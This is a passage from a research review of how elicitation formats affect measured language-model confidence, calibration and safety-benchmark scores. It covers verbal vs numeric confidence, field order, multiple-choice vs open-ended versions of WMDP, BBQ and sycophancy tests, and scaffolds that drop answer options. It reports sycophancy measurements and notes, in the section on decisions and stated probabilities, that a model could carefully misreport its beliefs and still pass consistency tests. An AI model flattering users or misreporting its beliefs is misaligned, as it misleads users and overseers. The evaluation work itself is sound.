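A provider may not enforce the minimum and maximum set in a schema. OpenAI says its Structured Outputs feature prevents errors such as missing required keys and invalid enumerated values. dottxt (also known as .txt) compared several providers in a documentation page it last verified in February 2026. It found that Anthropic's software development kit removes unsupported constraints from the schema, adds them to the field descriptions as text and checks the reply afterwards. It also found that Gemini silently ignores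 unsupported properties, and that Databricks, which offers Claude and other models, does not enforce length or size limits on objects and arrays.

An evaluator can test whether a particular service enforces numeric bounds by defining a field from 3 to 38 and instructing the model to write 95. A reply of 95 shows that the bounds are not enforced, while a reply of 9 suggests that the software cut the number short. Listing the allowed integers as enumerated values removes the need for minimum and maximum support, but the software can still cut a number off after its first digit.

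### Labels and numbers on the same questions

Kumaran collected confidence ratings, as both verbal labels and numbers, for the same answers from four models that answered without written reasoning. In separate calls, Kumaran showed each model its earlier answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. With one prompt, the model chose from ten labels ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each printed with a probability range. With the other, it gave an integer from 0 to 100. Kumaran converted each label to the midpoint of its range, so "Almost certain" became 0.95.

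| Questions | Model | ECE, labels | ECE, numbers | AUROC, labels | AUROC, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.246 | 0.276 | 0.560 | 0.555 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.351 | 0.421 | 0.533 | 0.507 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.587 | 0.606 |
| | Qwen 3 235B | 0.268 | 0.176 | 0.557 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.087 | 0.318 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.316 | 0.418 | 0.637 | 0.502 |
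| | GPT-4o | 0.408 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| | Qwen 3 235B | 0.311 | 0.347 | 0.645 | 0.675 |

Labels gave lower calibration error in six of the eight comparisons and better discrimination in five. For Qwen, numbers discriminated better than labels on both question sets, so neither format is a safe default. A small part of the calibration difference comes from the scales themselves, because a model that is certain of every answer is scored as 0.95 confident with labels and 1.00 with numbers.

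The two formats also differed in how many usable replies they produced. Of Gemma 4's 500 answers on MMLU-Pro, 391 had a valid confidence label and 296 had a valid number. The model was right on 49.4% of all the answers, 55.5% of those with a valid label and 60.0% of those with a valid number. The formats were therefore scored on different sets of questions, and missing replies were more common on questions the model got wrong. On the same set, Gemma 3 gave a valid label for every answer but no valid number for 193 of them.

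Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100 in 292 of its 296 valid numeric replies. Its confidence labels varied enough to partly separate right answers from wrong ones. The improvement could come from the words, the printed ranges or the smaller number of levels, since switching from numbers to labels changed all three at once.

The two formats often ranked the same answers differently. On SimpleQA, the rank correlation between a model's labels and its numbers was between 0.36 and 0.51. On MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 0.03 for Gemma 3 to 0.46 for Qwen. If the labels and numbers were rounded versions of the same internal estimate, these correlations should be much higher.

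Kumaran also asked each model whether to show its answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across eight models, and this gap did not differ significantly between labels and numbers. In the four models that answered without reasoning, calibrated token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence in either format, with AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. A better scale may therefore not be enough to make stated confidence track correctness.

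When an answer format uses verbal labels without numeric ranges, the evaluator has to convert the labels into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as humans and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they put "possible" at about 51 on average, versus about 37 in a synthesis of human studies. An evaluator who used the human figure for "possible" would therefore record a confidence about 14 points lower, on average, than the number the models give.

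The conversion also changed with the reply format. In a second condition, where the models gave a number and a short reason in a JSON record, each model's answers became more consistent, but the models differed more from one another. Petridis and colleagues attribute this to the explanation. However, the prompt listed the "number" field before the "reason" field, so a model that followed this order and did no hidden reasoning would have chosen the number first. The JSON format could explain some of the change. The researchers also tested each model in both directions, from a random number to a phrase and back to a number, and for a few models the final number matched the original no better than chance.

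### Merging two levels into one

Suppose the evaluator replaces percentages with labels, and the invented model now answers "high" wherever it had written 95% or 80%. All 100 answers carry the same label, and 79 are right. The calibration result depends on the number the evaluator assigns to "high":

| Confidence used in scoring | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 95% and 80% | 0.10 | 0.1705 | 0.61 |
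| "High" read as 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.1780 | 0.50 |
| "High" read as 0.79 | 0 | 0.1659 | 0.50 |

If every answer gets the same confidence label, all the answers fall into one bin, and an evaluator can always make the calibration error zero by setting the label's value to the overall accuracy. That value comes from the answer key, so an error of zero is no evidence that the model can judge its own answers. On new questions with a different accuracy, the error would no longer be zero.

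The lost information is the difference between a group that was right 85% of the time and one that was right 70% of the time. With both groups perfectly calibrated, the Brier score would be 0.1605. Merging them adds the variance of the two accuracies around the overall 79%:

$$0.6(0.85-0.79)^2 + 0.4(0.70-0.79)^2 = 0.0054,$$

which gives the 0.1659 in the table. ECE leaves this term out, and it is small even in the Brier score.

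If the evaluator has time to check only 40 answers, the original percentages would let them choose the 40 at 80%, which contain 12 of the 21 errors. With a single label, they would have to pick 40 at random and would find 8.4 errors on average. Gemma 4's percentages on MMLU-Pro were almost as uninformative as a single label. Its answers were 60% accurate when it reported 100, so reading each 100 as 60% would remove nearly all the calibration error but leave its AUROC at about 0.50.

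## Asking for a probability in prose, in a field or across several answers

Besides choosing a scale, the evaluator has to decide where the model reports its confidence. The model can state it in a sentence, in a numeric field before or after the answer, or as one of several probabilities for competing answers. The placement determines what the model has already written before it gives the number, and it can change what the number means.

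### Prose and fields

There is little direct evidence on whether a model states a different probability in prose than in a field. A clean experiment would keep the question and answer constant and ask for the confidence in a sentence, in a requested field and in an enforced field. The closest experiments leave out the prose version or change something else too. For instance, Petridis and colleagues compared plain numbers with JSON records, but they asked for a reason only in the JSON version.

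Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, had eleven open models sort texts into between 3 and 151 categories without written reasoning. In some prompts they requested only a label, and in others a JSON record with a label and a confidence. The choice of confidence method rarely had a significant effect on accuracy, so adding a confidence field seems to do little harm to these models' classification accuracy. However, they never requested the confidence in prose.

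Their scoring rules could also make calibration appear to depend on the format. An unreadable reply counts as a wrong answer, and a missing confidence counts as 100%. An unreadable reply therefore gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and if 5% of a model's replies are unreadable, they add 0.05 to its average. A model would look worse calibrated in a format it more often failed to write correctly, even if its readable confidence values were the same.

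Forecasting research offers indirect evidence, because it has varied the prose that comes before a number while keeping the number's format fixed. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions about future events. All 38 prompts asked for the forecast as a percentage on a final line, and 37 of them added an instruction, such as to reason step by step or to start from a base rate.

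| Added instruction | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 points | – |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 17.5 points | +0.033 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

Writing more before the number made the forecasts bolder in these cases, but not reliably more accurate. The last two instructions made them significantly worse. An evaluator who switches from prose to a bare field usually removes the writing before the number, so the forecasts could become less bold even if the field itself has no effect.

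Many prompts combine these changes. One printed in *PIE* (2025) asks for a JSON record with the answer first and the confidence second, and forbids any explanation. If its results differed from those of a prose prompt, the cause could be the JSON format, the order or the missing explanation.

Larger models may be less sensitive to such choices. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that their reported confidence was more stable across several wordings of the request, including different numeric ranges. Given all this evidence, moving a probability from prose to a field will probably change it for some models, but the evidence doesn't show in which direction or by how much.

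### Confidence before or after the answer

A confidence field placed before the answer asks a different question from one placed after it. *CALIBER* makes the distinction with conditional probabilities. For a question $x$, a chain of reasoning $z$ and an answer $\hat{y}$, the two targets are

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{right} \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{right} \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

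The probability a model reports can mean either the chance that it will solve the question, whatever reasoning it goes on to produce, or the chance that a particular answer is right.

Suppose a model attempts one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. The reasoning goes smoothly in 50 attempts, of which 45 are right, and runs into trouble in the other 50, of which 15 are right. If the model states its confidence before answering, the best value is 60% every time. If it states its confidence afterwards, the best values are 90% for the smooth attempts and 30% for the troubled ones.

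| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| After: 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the later one helps identify wrong answers. Reversing two fields in a record can therefore change the Brier score and AUROC even when the model's capacity for self-assessment stays the same. Field order may matter less if the model reasons before its visible reply, because even a confidence field at the top of the record then comes after the reasoning.

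In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, estimate their chance of answering a question correctly, answer it, and then estimate the chance that their answer was right. There were 1,800 questions each in factual recall, logic and mathematics. In nearly all settings, the second estimate was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the gains were generally modest. They were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can expose difficulties that the question doesn't show, and smaller in factual recall.

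Kale asked for the two estimates in separate prompts, so this is evidence more about timing than about the order of fields in one record. Cook and Song did test field order, using one JSON format that put the confidence before the label and another that put it after. Their methods that used only the model's written output, which included these two formats and repeated sampling, had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. Methods that scored the labels by token probability reached 0.74 to 0.77. Changing the order therefore moved the average by at most 0.09, and both orders scored below the token-probability methods. The models wrote no reasoning, so there was less text on which to base a confidence given after the label.

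Even a confidence stated after the answer can leave out information the model has. Kale trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the open models' answers were right. On factual recall and logic, the probes' calibration error was just over half that of the stated confidence, and their AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher. The probes were trained on answers already marked right or wrong, an advantage the models didn't have when they stated their confidence.

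### One answer, three ranked answers or all nine

An evaluator can ask a model for a single confidence, a ranked list of likely answers with a probability for each, or a probability for every possible answer. Asking for a full distribution can make the answers worse, even though it looks like the most informative option.

Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, asked MedGemma-27b-it, a medical model that reads images, to classify microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt asked for the three most likely types with probabilities, and another asked for probabilities for all nine. No software enforced either format. On 10,004 images, accuracy was 38.2% with the ranked list and 22.2% with the nine probabilities. On 7,180 images from another clinical site, the figures were 42.2% and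 27.2%. Random guessing would score 11.1%, and two other nine-type prompts did no better than that in a pilot with 100 images.

The prompts differed in more than the number of types, because the nine-type prompt also ended by forbidding commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Sinhal and colleagues therefore wrote a third prompt that asked for all nine probabilities without these restrictions, and raised the output limit because the model now reasoned at length. They tested it on 1,800 images from each site.

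| Request | Accuracy, first site | Accuracy, second site | Share of answers naming the commonest type | Readable replies | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked top three | 38.7% | 39.5% | 26% | 99% | 37 |
| All nine, with the ban | 17.8% | 19.6% | 82% | 93% | 86 |
| All nine, without the ban | 38.2% | 39.9% | 21% | 86% | 480 |

The last three columns are for the first site. On images where both nine-type prompts gave a readable reply, removing the ban raised accuracy by about 19 points at each site. With no ban in either prompt, asking for nine probabilities instead of three did not detectably change accuracy, although a loss of about three points at the first site or five at the second remains possible. When the prompt asked for the full distribution without the ban, 14% of replies were unreadable, and the replies were 13 times as long as the ranked lists.

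It isn't clear which part of the ban lowered accuracy. The long replies suggest that the model needed to reason, but the ranked list produced the same accuracy in 37 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. The list did let the model name a first choice, and that may have been enough. A prompt that permits reasoning but still forbids a chosen answer would help separate the two explanations.

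The ban also led the model to give each of the nine types a probability of zero for about 7% of the images in the full test. When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey field, the model did this in all 1,800 calls, whereas the ranked-list prompt nearly always returned 70% for background, 20% for fat and 10% for debris. Those calls were identical and ran at temperature zero, so they amount to one repeated test. A record with nine typed fields would accept the zeros, because each is a valid probability, so catching them requires a check that the values sum to one.

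Three general-purpose vision models were much less affected. With the ban in place, switching from three types to nine lowered their scores by 2 to 5 points, compared with more than 20 for MedGemma. One of the three, Mistral-Small-3.1, was about as accurate as MedGemma with the ranked list, so a simple difference in ability doesn't explain the gap. MedGemma was the only one of the four with medical training, but testing only one medical model isn't enough to tell whether that was the reason.

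The ranked list predicted errors better than a single confidence figure. At the first site, the AUROC of MedGemma's single stated confidence was 0.50, no better than chance. Sinhal and colleagues measured how widely each ranked list spread its probability, counting any probability left over from the three values as a fourth outcome. This measure had an AUROC of 0.59 at the first site and 0.68 at the second. Applied to the five most probable tokens at the start of the answer, it reached 0.72 and 0.71. The list is therefore a useful but weaker substitute when an evaluator can't see token probabilities.

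Asking for several answers has improved calibration in some earlier tests and worsened it in others. *Hearsay or Fact?* reviews a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave one or four answers, with a probability for each. Giving four answers lowered ECE on the question sets SciQ and TruthfulQA but raised it on TriviaQA. In a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, giving a distribution that summed to 1 lowered ECE and the Brier score on several question sets with a fixed list of answers, but raised both for Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics, where answers are open-ended.

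### Several estimates of one probability

An evaluator can also ask for several estimates of the same probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* compared a single estimate with a set of five candidate estimates, each with a weight. The weights summed to 1, and the researcher used them to calculate a weighted mean. The models judged how likely a statement was, such as "it rained", before and after learning something that should raise or lower its probability. The main tests covered 15 model configurations and 23,400 planned requests.

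In all 15 configurations, the five-candidate format produced fewer estimates at the ends of the scale, with reductions of 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. This matters for measuring updates because an estimate of 100% can't rise when the model is given supporting evidence.

Averaging causes some of the reduction. If a model assigns weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to candidates of 100%, 95% and 90%, the weighted mean is 97.5%, even though most of the weight is on 100%. The mean can reach 100% only if every candidate with any weight is 100%. Fewer extreme values are therefore weak evidence that the model has become less certain.

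The averaging also seems to explain why most models moved their estimates less in response to new information. The average movement in the expected direction ranged from 13.7 points smaller to 0.5 points larger than with single estimates. For one Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, it was 2.85 points smaller with the weighted mean, 6.98 points smaller with a plain average of the candidates, and 0.64 points larger with only the highest-weighted candidate. An exploratory analysis found the same ordering in 14 of the 15 configurations. An evaluator who uses this format should keep the separate candidates and weights as well as the mean.

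Reasoning before giving a single estimate also reduced extreme values in a smaller test with two OpenAI models. The share of estimates at the ends of the scale fell from 13.3% to 8.7% for one model and from 18.0% to 10.7% for the other. In the forecasting study, step-by-step reasoning moved estimates further from 50%. The two results are compatible, since a forecast can move from 50% to 70% without coming near either end of the scale, but neither shows that reasoning generally makes a model more or less cautious.

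None of these results show which format is better calibrated. The data record only whether new information should raise or lower the probability, not by how much, so a smaller change in the reported probability could be better or worse.

### Stated distributions and repeated choices

When a question has many possible answers, an evaluator can ask a model to describe a distribution over them in one reply, or ask it for one choice many times and count the results. These methods can give very different distributions. In tests by Toney-Wails and Wails, DeepSeek-Chat described the distribution of a fair die but answered 4 every time it was asked to roll the die.

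Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, used the first method. They described a traveller and a departure airport, listed 300 US airports and asked for the probability of each destination. They requested a JSON record but did not enforce the format, and they set the temperature to 0.2. For four departure airports, a single reply from Llama-3.3-70B gave some probability to between 15 and 19 destinations. Pooling 20 replies raised the number of destinations to between 32 and 43.

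A model that assigns probability to several destinations could reasonably choose the same one every time it is asked. If it estimates that 30% of such travellers would go to Orlando and 20% to Denver, Orlando is its best guess for any one traveller. Orlando's sampled frequency would then be 100% and its stated probability 30%, and the two figures would be consistent. To make them comparable, the prompt would have to ask the model to draw a destination at random in proportion to the probabilities, and the die experiment suggests that models can be bad at this.

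A varied distribution can look more realistic than a single repeated choice without being calibrated. Huang and colleagues tested whether the distributions were reproducible, but not whether they matched actual travel. Each model's most probable destinations settled quickly as replies accumulated, but they differed between models. Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters named the same five leading destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. The models' distributions can't all be close to the true one, and consistent replies from one model don't show that its distribution is.

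### Whether decisions match stated probabilities

An evaluator can check a stated probability against the model's decisions as well as against outcomes. If a model reports a 30% chance that a patient has heart disease, its decision about that patient should reflect that estimate.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, collected the two separately. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, with the same patient details, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The researchers didn't need to know how the model weighed a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, because their main test holds for any such weighting. Once the stated probability $p$ is known, the decision $a$ should carry no further information about the patient's true condition $\theta$:

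$$a \perp \theta \mid p.$$

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. Its probability is calibrated for this group. But suppose it also diagnoses the disease in 50 of them, 20 of whom have it, and rules it out in the other 50, 10 of whom have it. The disease rate is 40% in the first group and 20% in the second, so the model's decisions contain information that the stated 30% left out.

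Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. As the example suggests, recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix this.

Some failures were much larger than others. For each combination, the researchers predicted the patient's condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama and by 4.9% to 6.2% for the other three models, and in several combinations it made almost no difference. For the stronger models, the stated probability was a fairly good but incomplete summary of the information in the decisions.

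The missing information need not reflect a hidden belief, because the decision could be informative even if the model tried to report its estimate accurately each time. A model that rounds 27% and 33% to 30% discards a distinction that its decisions could still reflect. The separate conversations may also matter, since the model could overlook a symptom when estimating and notice it when deciding.

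In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and six others were consistent with at least a weak version of the pattern. Only Llama on the fever task violated it. Yamin and colleagues also tried a prompt saying that the probabilities would be scored by squared error. This changed Llama's probabilities much more than asking again did, while for the other models the two changes were similar in size.

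Passing both tests would not prove that a model believes what it states. A random probability paired with a random decision passes the independence test, and a model that misreported its beliefs carefully enough could pass both.

The link that Kumaran found between stated confidence and abstention also appears in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Four models' confidence labels separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, but they helped predict when the models would abstain, even after accounting for a better-calibrated confidence measure. Replacing each label with the accuracy observed for it on a separate set of questions reduced the labels' ECE from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032.

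### Scoring a free-form answer with a probability

A forecasting question such as "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?" has no fixed list of answers, so a model can't give a probability for each. It can give one name and the probability $q$ that the name is right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, score such a reply with an adapted Brier score in which higher is better:

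$$S(q) = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A right answer at 80% scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. At 0% the score is zero either way.

To see which probability a model should report, let $p$ be the true probability that its answer is right. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

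The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the score otherwise, so the expected score peaks at the true probability. With $p = 0.6$, reporting 60% gives an average score of 0.36, while reporting 30% or 90% gives 0.27.

The height of the peak is $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer. If one name has a 50% chance and another 30%, the first can earn 0.25 and the second only 0.09. But the model gets no credit for giving the second name a substantial probability, whereas a ranked list might give it some.

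Averaged over many questions, this score equals accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score. The invented model from the first section, with an accuracy of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.1705, would get 0.6195. A format that lowers accuracy can therefore lower this score even if the model's confidence stays perfectly calibrated.

A model trained on this score gains little from trying unlikely answers. A name with a 5% chance of being right can earn at most 0.0025 on average. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this score alone reduced exploration on hard questions, and that rewarding only accuracy harmed calibration, so they combined the two rewards. Adding a fixed bonus for a right answer doesn't change the best value of $q$, because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability.

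The derivation assumes that the scorer recognises every right answer. Free-form answers usually need a grader, since "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" should count as the same person. If the grader makes mistakes, a model gets the best average score by reporting the probability that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, an answer with a 95% chance of being right has a 90.5% chance of acceptance ($0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05$). A model that correctly reports 95% will then look overconfident by 4.5 percentage points.

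## Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of capability and risk tests

In a multiple-choice test, a model chooses from a list containing the right answer and several wrong ones. In an open-ended version, it gets only the question and has to produce the answer itself. Developers and outside evaluators use both in capability tests and risk assessments, and the same model can score very differently on them.

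### Recognising an answer and producing one

On a knowledge question, a model can often pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. It may guess, rule out some of the wrong options or find clues in the wording. Suppose it can produce the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks the right option on the rest with probability $g$. Its multiple-choice score is then

$$m = k + (1-k)\,g.$$

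A model that can produce the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest scores 70% on average. If it can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, it scores 80%.

Models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that appears in many risk assessments. The longest option is correct in 42% of its biology questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). A small model, gemma-2b-it, answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and it did so for 39 of them without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used three larger models to find biology questions that models could answer from the options alone. Removing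 those left 868 of the original 1,273.

Removing the options prevents these shortcuts and the effects of option order, as *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) notes for questions about images. But some questions depend on their options. "Which of the following genes" makes no sense without a list, and if it is reworded as "What genes", the question may have more right answers than the answer key accepts. For *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues had to reword 830 of WMDP's 3,668 questions to make an open-ended version.

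In tests of bias or flattery, the open-ended version records what a model writes when given no options, while the multiple-choice version records which of the offered answers it prefers, and these may include answers it would never have written. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two formats often tested different behaviours.

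### The same 220 questions in both formats

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Each model answered every question directly and through a set-up in which three calls each answered the full question and a fourth combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 evaluations. Combining answers barely changed the overall scores, so the table pools the two set-ups.

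| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

BBQ's questions are about people from different social groups, and the right answer to some of them is that the passage does not give enough information. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, and the sycophancy score is the share of replies that resist the user's opinion. Higher scores are better on all five tests. The difference for facts about AI could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

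A program extracted the letter from each multiple-choice reply and checked it against the key, while a grader scored the open-ended replies using separate instructions for each test. Gringras stresses that the differences between the two formats therefore reflect the whole procedure, including the scoring, and not a change in the models' underlying safety.

For example, about four-fifths of the difference between formats on BBQ came from 28 questions where the passage does contain the answer. On these, the models scored 91.1% in multiple choice and 99.3% open-ended. A model that wrongly replies that the passage doesn't give the answer loses the point in multiple choice, but a grader looking for bias might accept the same reply. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ replies found no lenient verdicts, although a language model did the auditing. Having the open-ended grader also score the text of each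 chosen option would help separate the effect of format from the effect of scoring.

On MMLU, every model scored 7.0 to 11.0 points higher in multiple choice. Three of the 50 open-ended questions still referred to the missing options. Excluding those questions reduced the difference in the direct runs from 8.8 points to 6.0, which is about the 6-point gain from guessing that the formula above gives with $k = 0.76$ and $g = 0.25$. Some of the remaining wrong replies were requests for missing information, so faulty questions may also explain part of the remaining difference.

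The difference between the two formats was largest for sycophancy. Gringras suggests this is because the multiple-choice version shows the model the agreeable answer, while in the open-ended version the model has to write its own, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Options lost inside a scaffold

Gringras ran this comparison because of a puzzling result in a larger study of scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. That study scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. In one scaffold, called map-reduce, the model splits a task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and then combines the answers. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses from 75.9% to 68.6%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 64.2%. These drops don't necessarily mean that delegating work makes models less safe.

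Recordings of the calls suggested another explanation. Marked answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only eight of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. The model had dropped the options when it split the task. The final call received the full question and its options again, and had to choose a letter using answers that the earlier calls had written without the options. The result looked like any other multiple-choice reply, so an evaluator who read only the final output would not have noticed that the options had been missing from earlier calls.

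Gringras then added the options to every call for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

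Opus regained 29 of the 32 safe answers it had lost, while Llama regained none of its 15. Losing the options therefore seems to explain much of the drop in safe answers for some models but not for all. The added text also changed the prompts in other ways, so the share of answers regained is not an exact measure of the missing options' effect.

The models scored higher without options on both BBQ and TruthfulQA in the 220-question experiment, so open-ended answers are not inherently worse on these tests. The trouble may come from mixing the formats, because a sensible open-ended answer to a sub-question can still lead to the wrong letter when the final call has to match it to a list of options.

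### Changes in level and changes in order

A format that lowers every model's score by ten points changes the level of the scores but not the order of the models. A developer choosing the best of several models could ignore the change, but a regulator with a fixed pass mark could not. If $m_i$ is model $i$'s multiple-choice score and $d_i$ is the change in its score when the test becomes open-ended, model 2 overtakes model 1 when

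$$d_2 - d_1 > m_1 - m_2.$$

The order can therefore change only if the format affects one model more than another, and by more than the original distance between them.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. Most of the study used five-option multiple choice, but for one day in April 2026 they asked the questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form, giving 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% in multiple choice and between 70.2% and 71.1% in free text, depending on which of three graders scored the replies. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The models ranked in the same order in both formats under all three graders.

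Weaker models lost the most without the options, which widened the gaps between models. Guessing on the multiple-choice version would have this effect, because weaker models have more questions to guess on, but blind guessing among five options would have raised the average only to about 77%. If the chatbots also got right in multiple choice every question they got right in free text, they must have picked the right option on about 55% of the remaining questions to reach 86.9%. The options may have helped them eliminate wrong answers or given them something to search for.

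The chatbots' wide range of ability weakens this evidence for a stable order. Their scores ran from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main study, so a change of format would reorder many of them only if it affected some much more than others. Gemini 3 Pro also answered only 100 of the day's 150 questions, so its rank is less certain.

In Gringras's sycophancy test, the order did change. The table also gives each model's multiple-choice score on the main study's set of 500 questions.

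| Model | Multiple choice, 70 questions | Open-ended, same 70 questions | Multiple choice, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 11.0% |

On the 70 questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points in multiple choice but trailed it by 15 in the open-ended version, where Mistral also overtook DeepSeek. On the 500 questions, however, Opus led GPT-5.2 even in multiple choice, so a different set of questions alone could reverse their order. Seventy questions are too few to show that changing the format would reorder these models in a larger test.

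The results may differ because the tests measure different things. Both versions of a news question depend on finding the same fact, so a better model should score higher on both. A sycophancy score also depends on how strongly a model reacts to seeing the agreeable answer, and models may differ in this regardless of ability. On MMLU, the gap Gringras measured between formats varied by only four points across models, so models more than four points apart would have ranked in the same order in both formats.

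### One passage with several answer slots

Two fixed formats can also produce different results. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave open models short passages that contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and changed only the answer slot at the end of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked an ordinary yes-or-no question about whether one thing caused another, and 98.8% of the time when it chose between two labelled arrows showing the possible directions of causation. An evaluator's conclusion about whether the model could follow the passages would therefore depend on which slot they used.

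The 26.3% may be unusually low, because the same model got 38 of 80 such questions right (47.5%) in the paper's main yes-or-no test. Both figures are far below 98.8%. Mistral-7B and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters also did best on the arrow choice and worst on the yes-or-no questions.

The new slot also changed the question slightly, from whether a causal link exists (yes or no) to which way an assumed link runs (an arrow). A model could pick the arrow from smoking to cancer without using the passage, because the reverse is implausible. This shortcut is a less likely explanation because the model still told paired questions apart when placeholders replaced the names. The yes and no labels don't seem to cause the gap, since a large gap remained when Ding and Zhang replaced them with true and false, with their Chinese equivalents or with A and B.

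Ding and Zhang also trained a linear probe, like those in Kale's confidence experiment, to read the answer from the models' internal activations. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time. They conclude that a model can wrongly answer "no" even when it has the relevant information. But they acknowledge that the probe's label was partly confounded with the question format, and a probe trained on one wording often failed on another. The models are also small or old by current standards. The effect of the answer slot on accuracy is therefore better established than the explanation for it.

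When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned step by step, its share of "yes" answers on these items also rose, from 11.3% to 78.7%. A bare yes-or-no field may therefore understate what a model can do, as an answer-only JSON record does, because it leaves no room for written reasoning.

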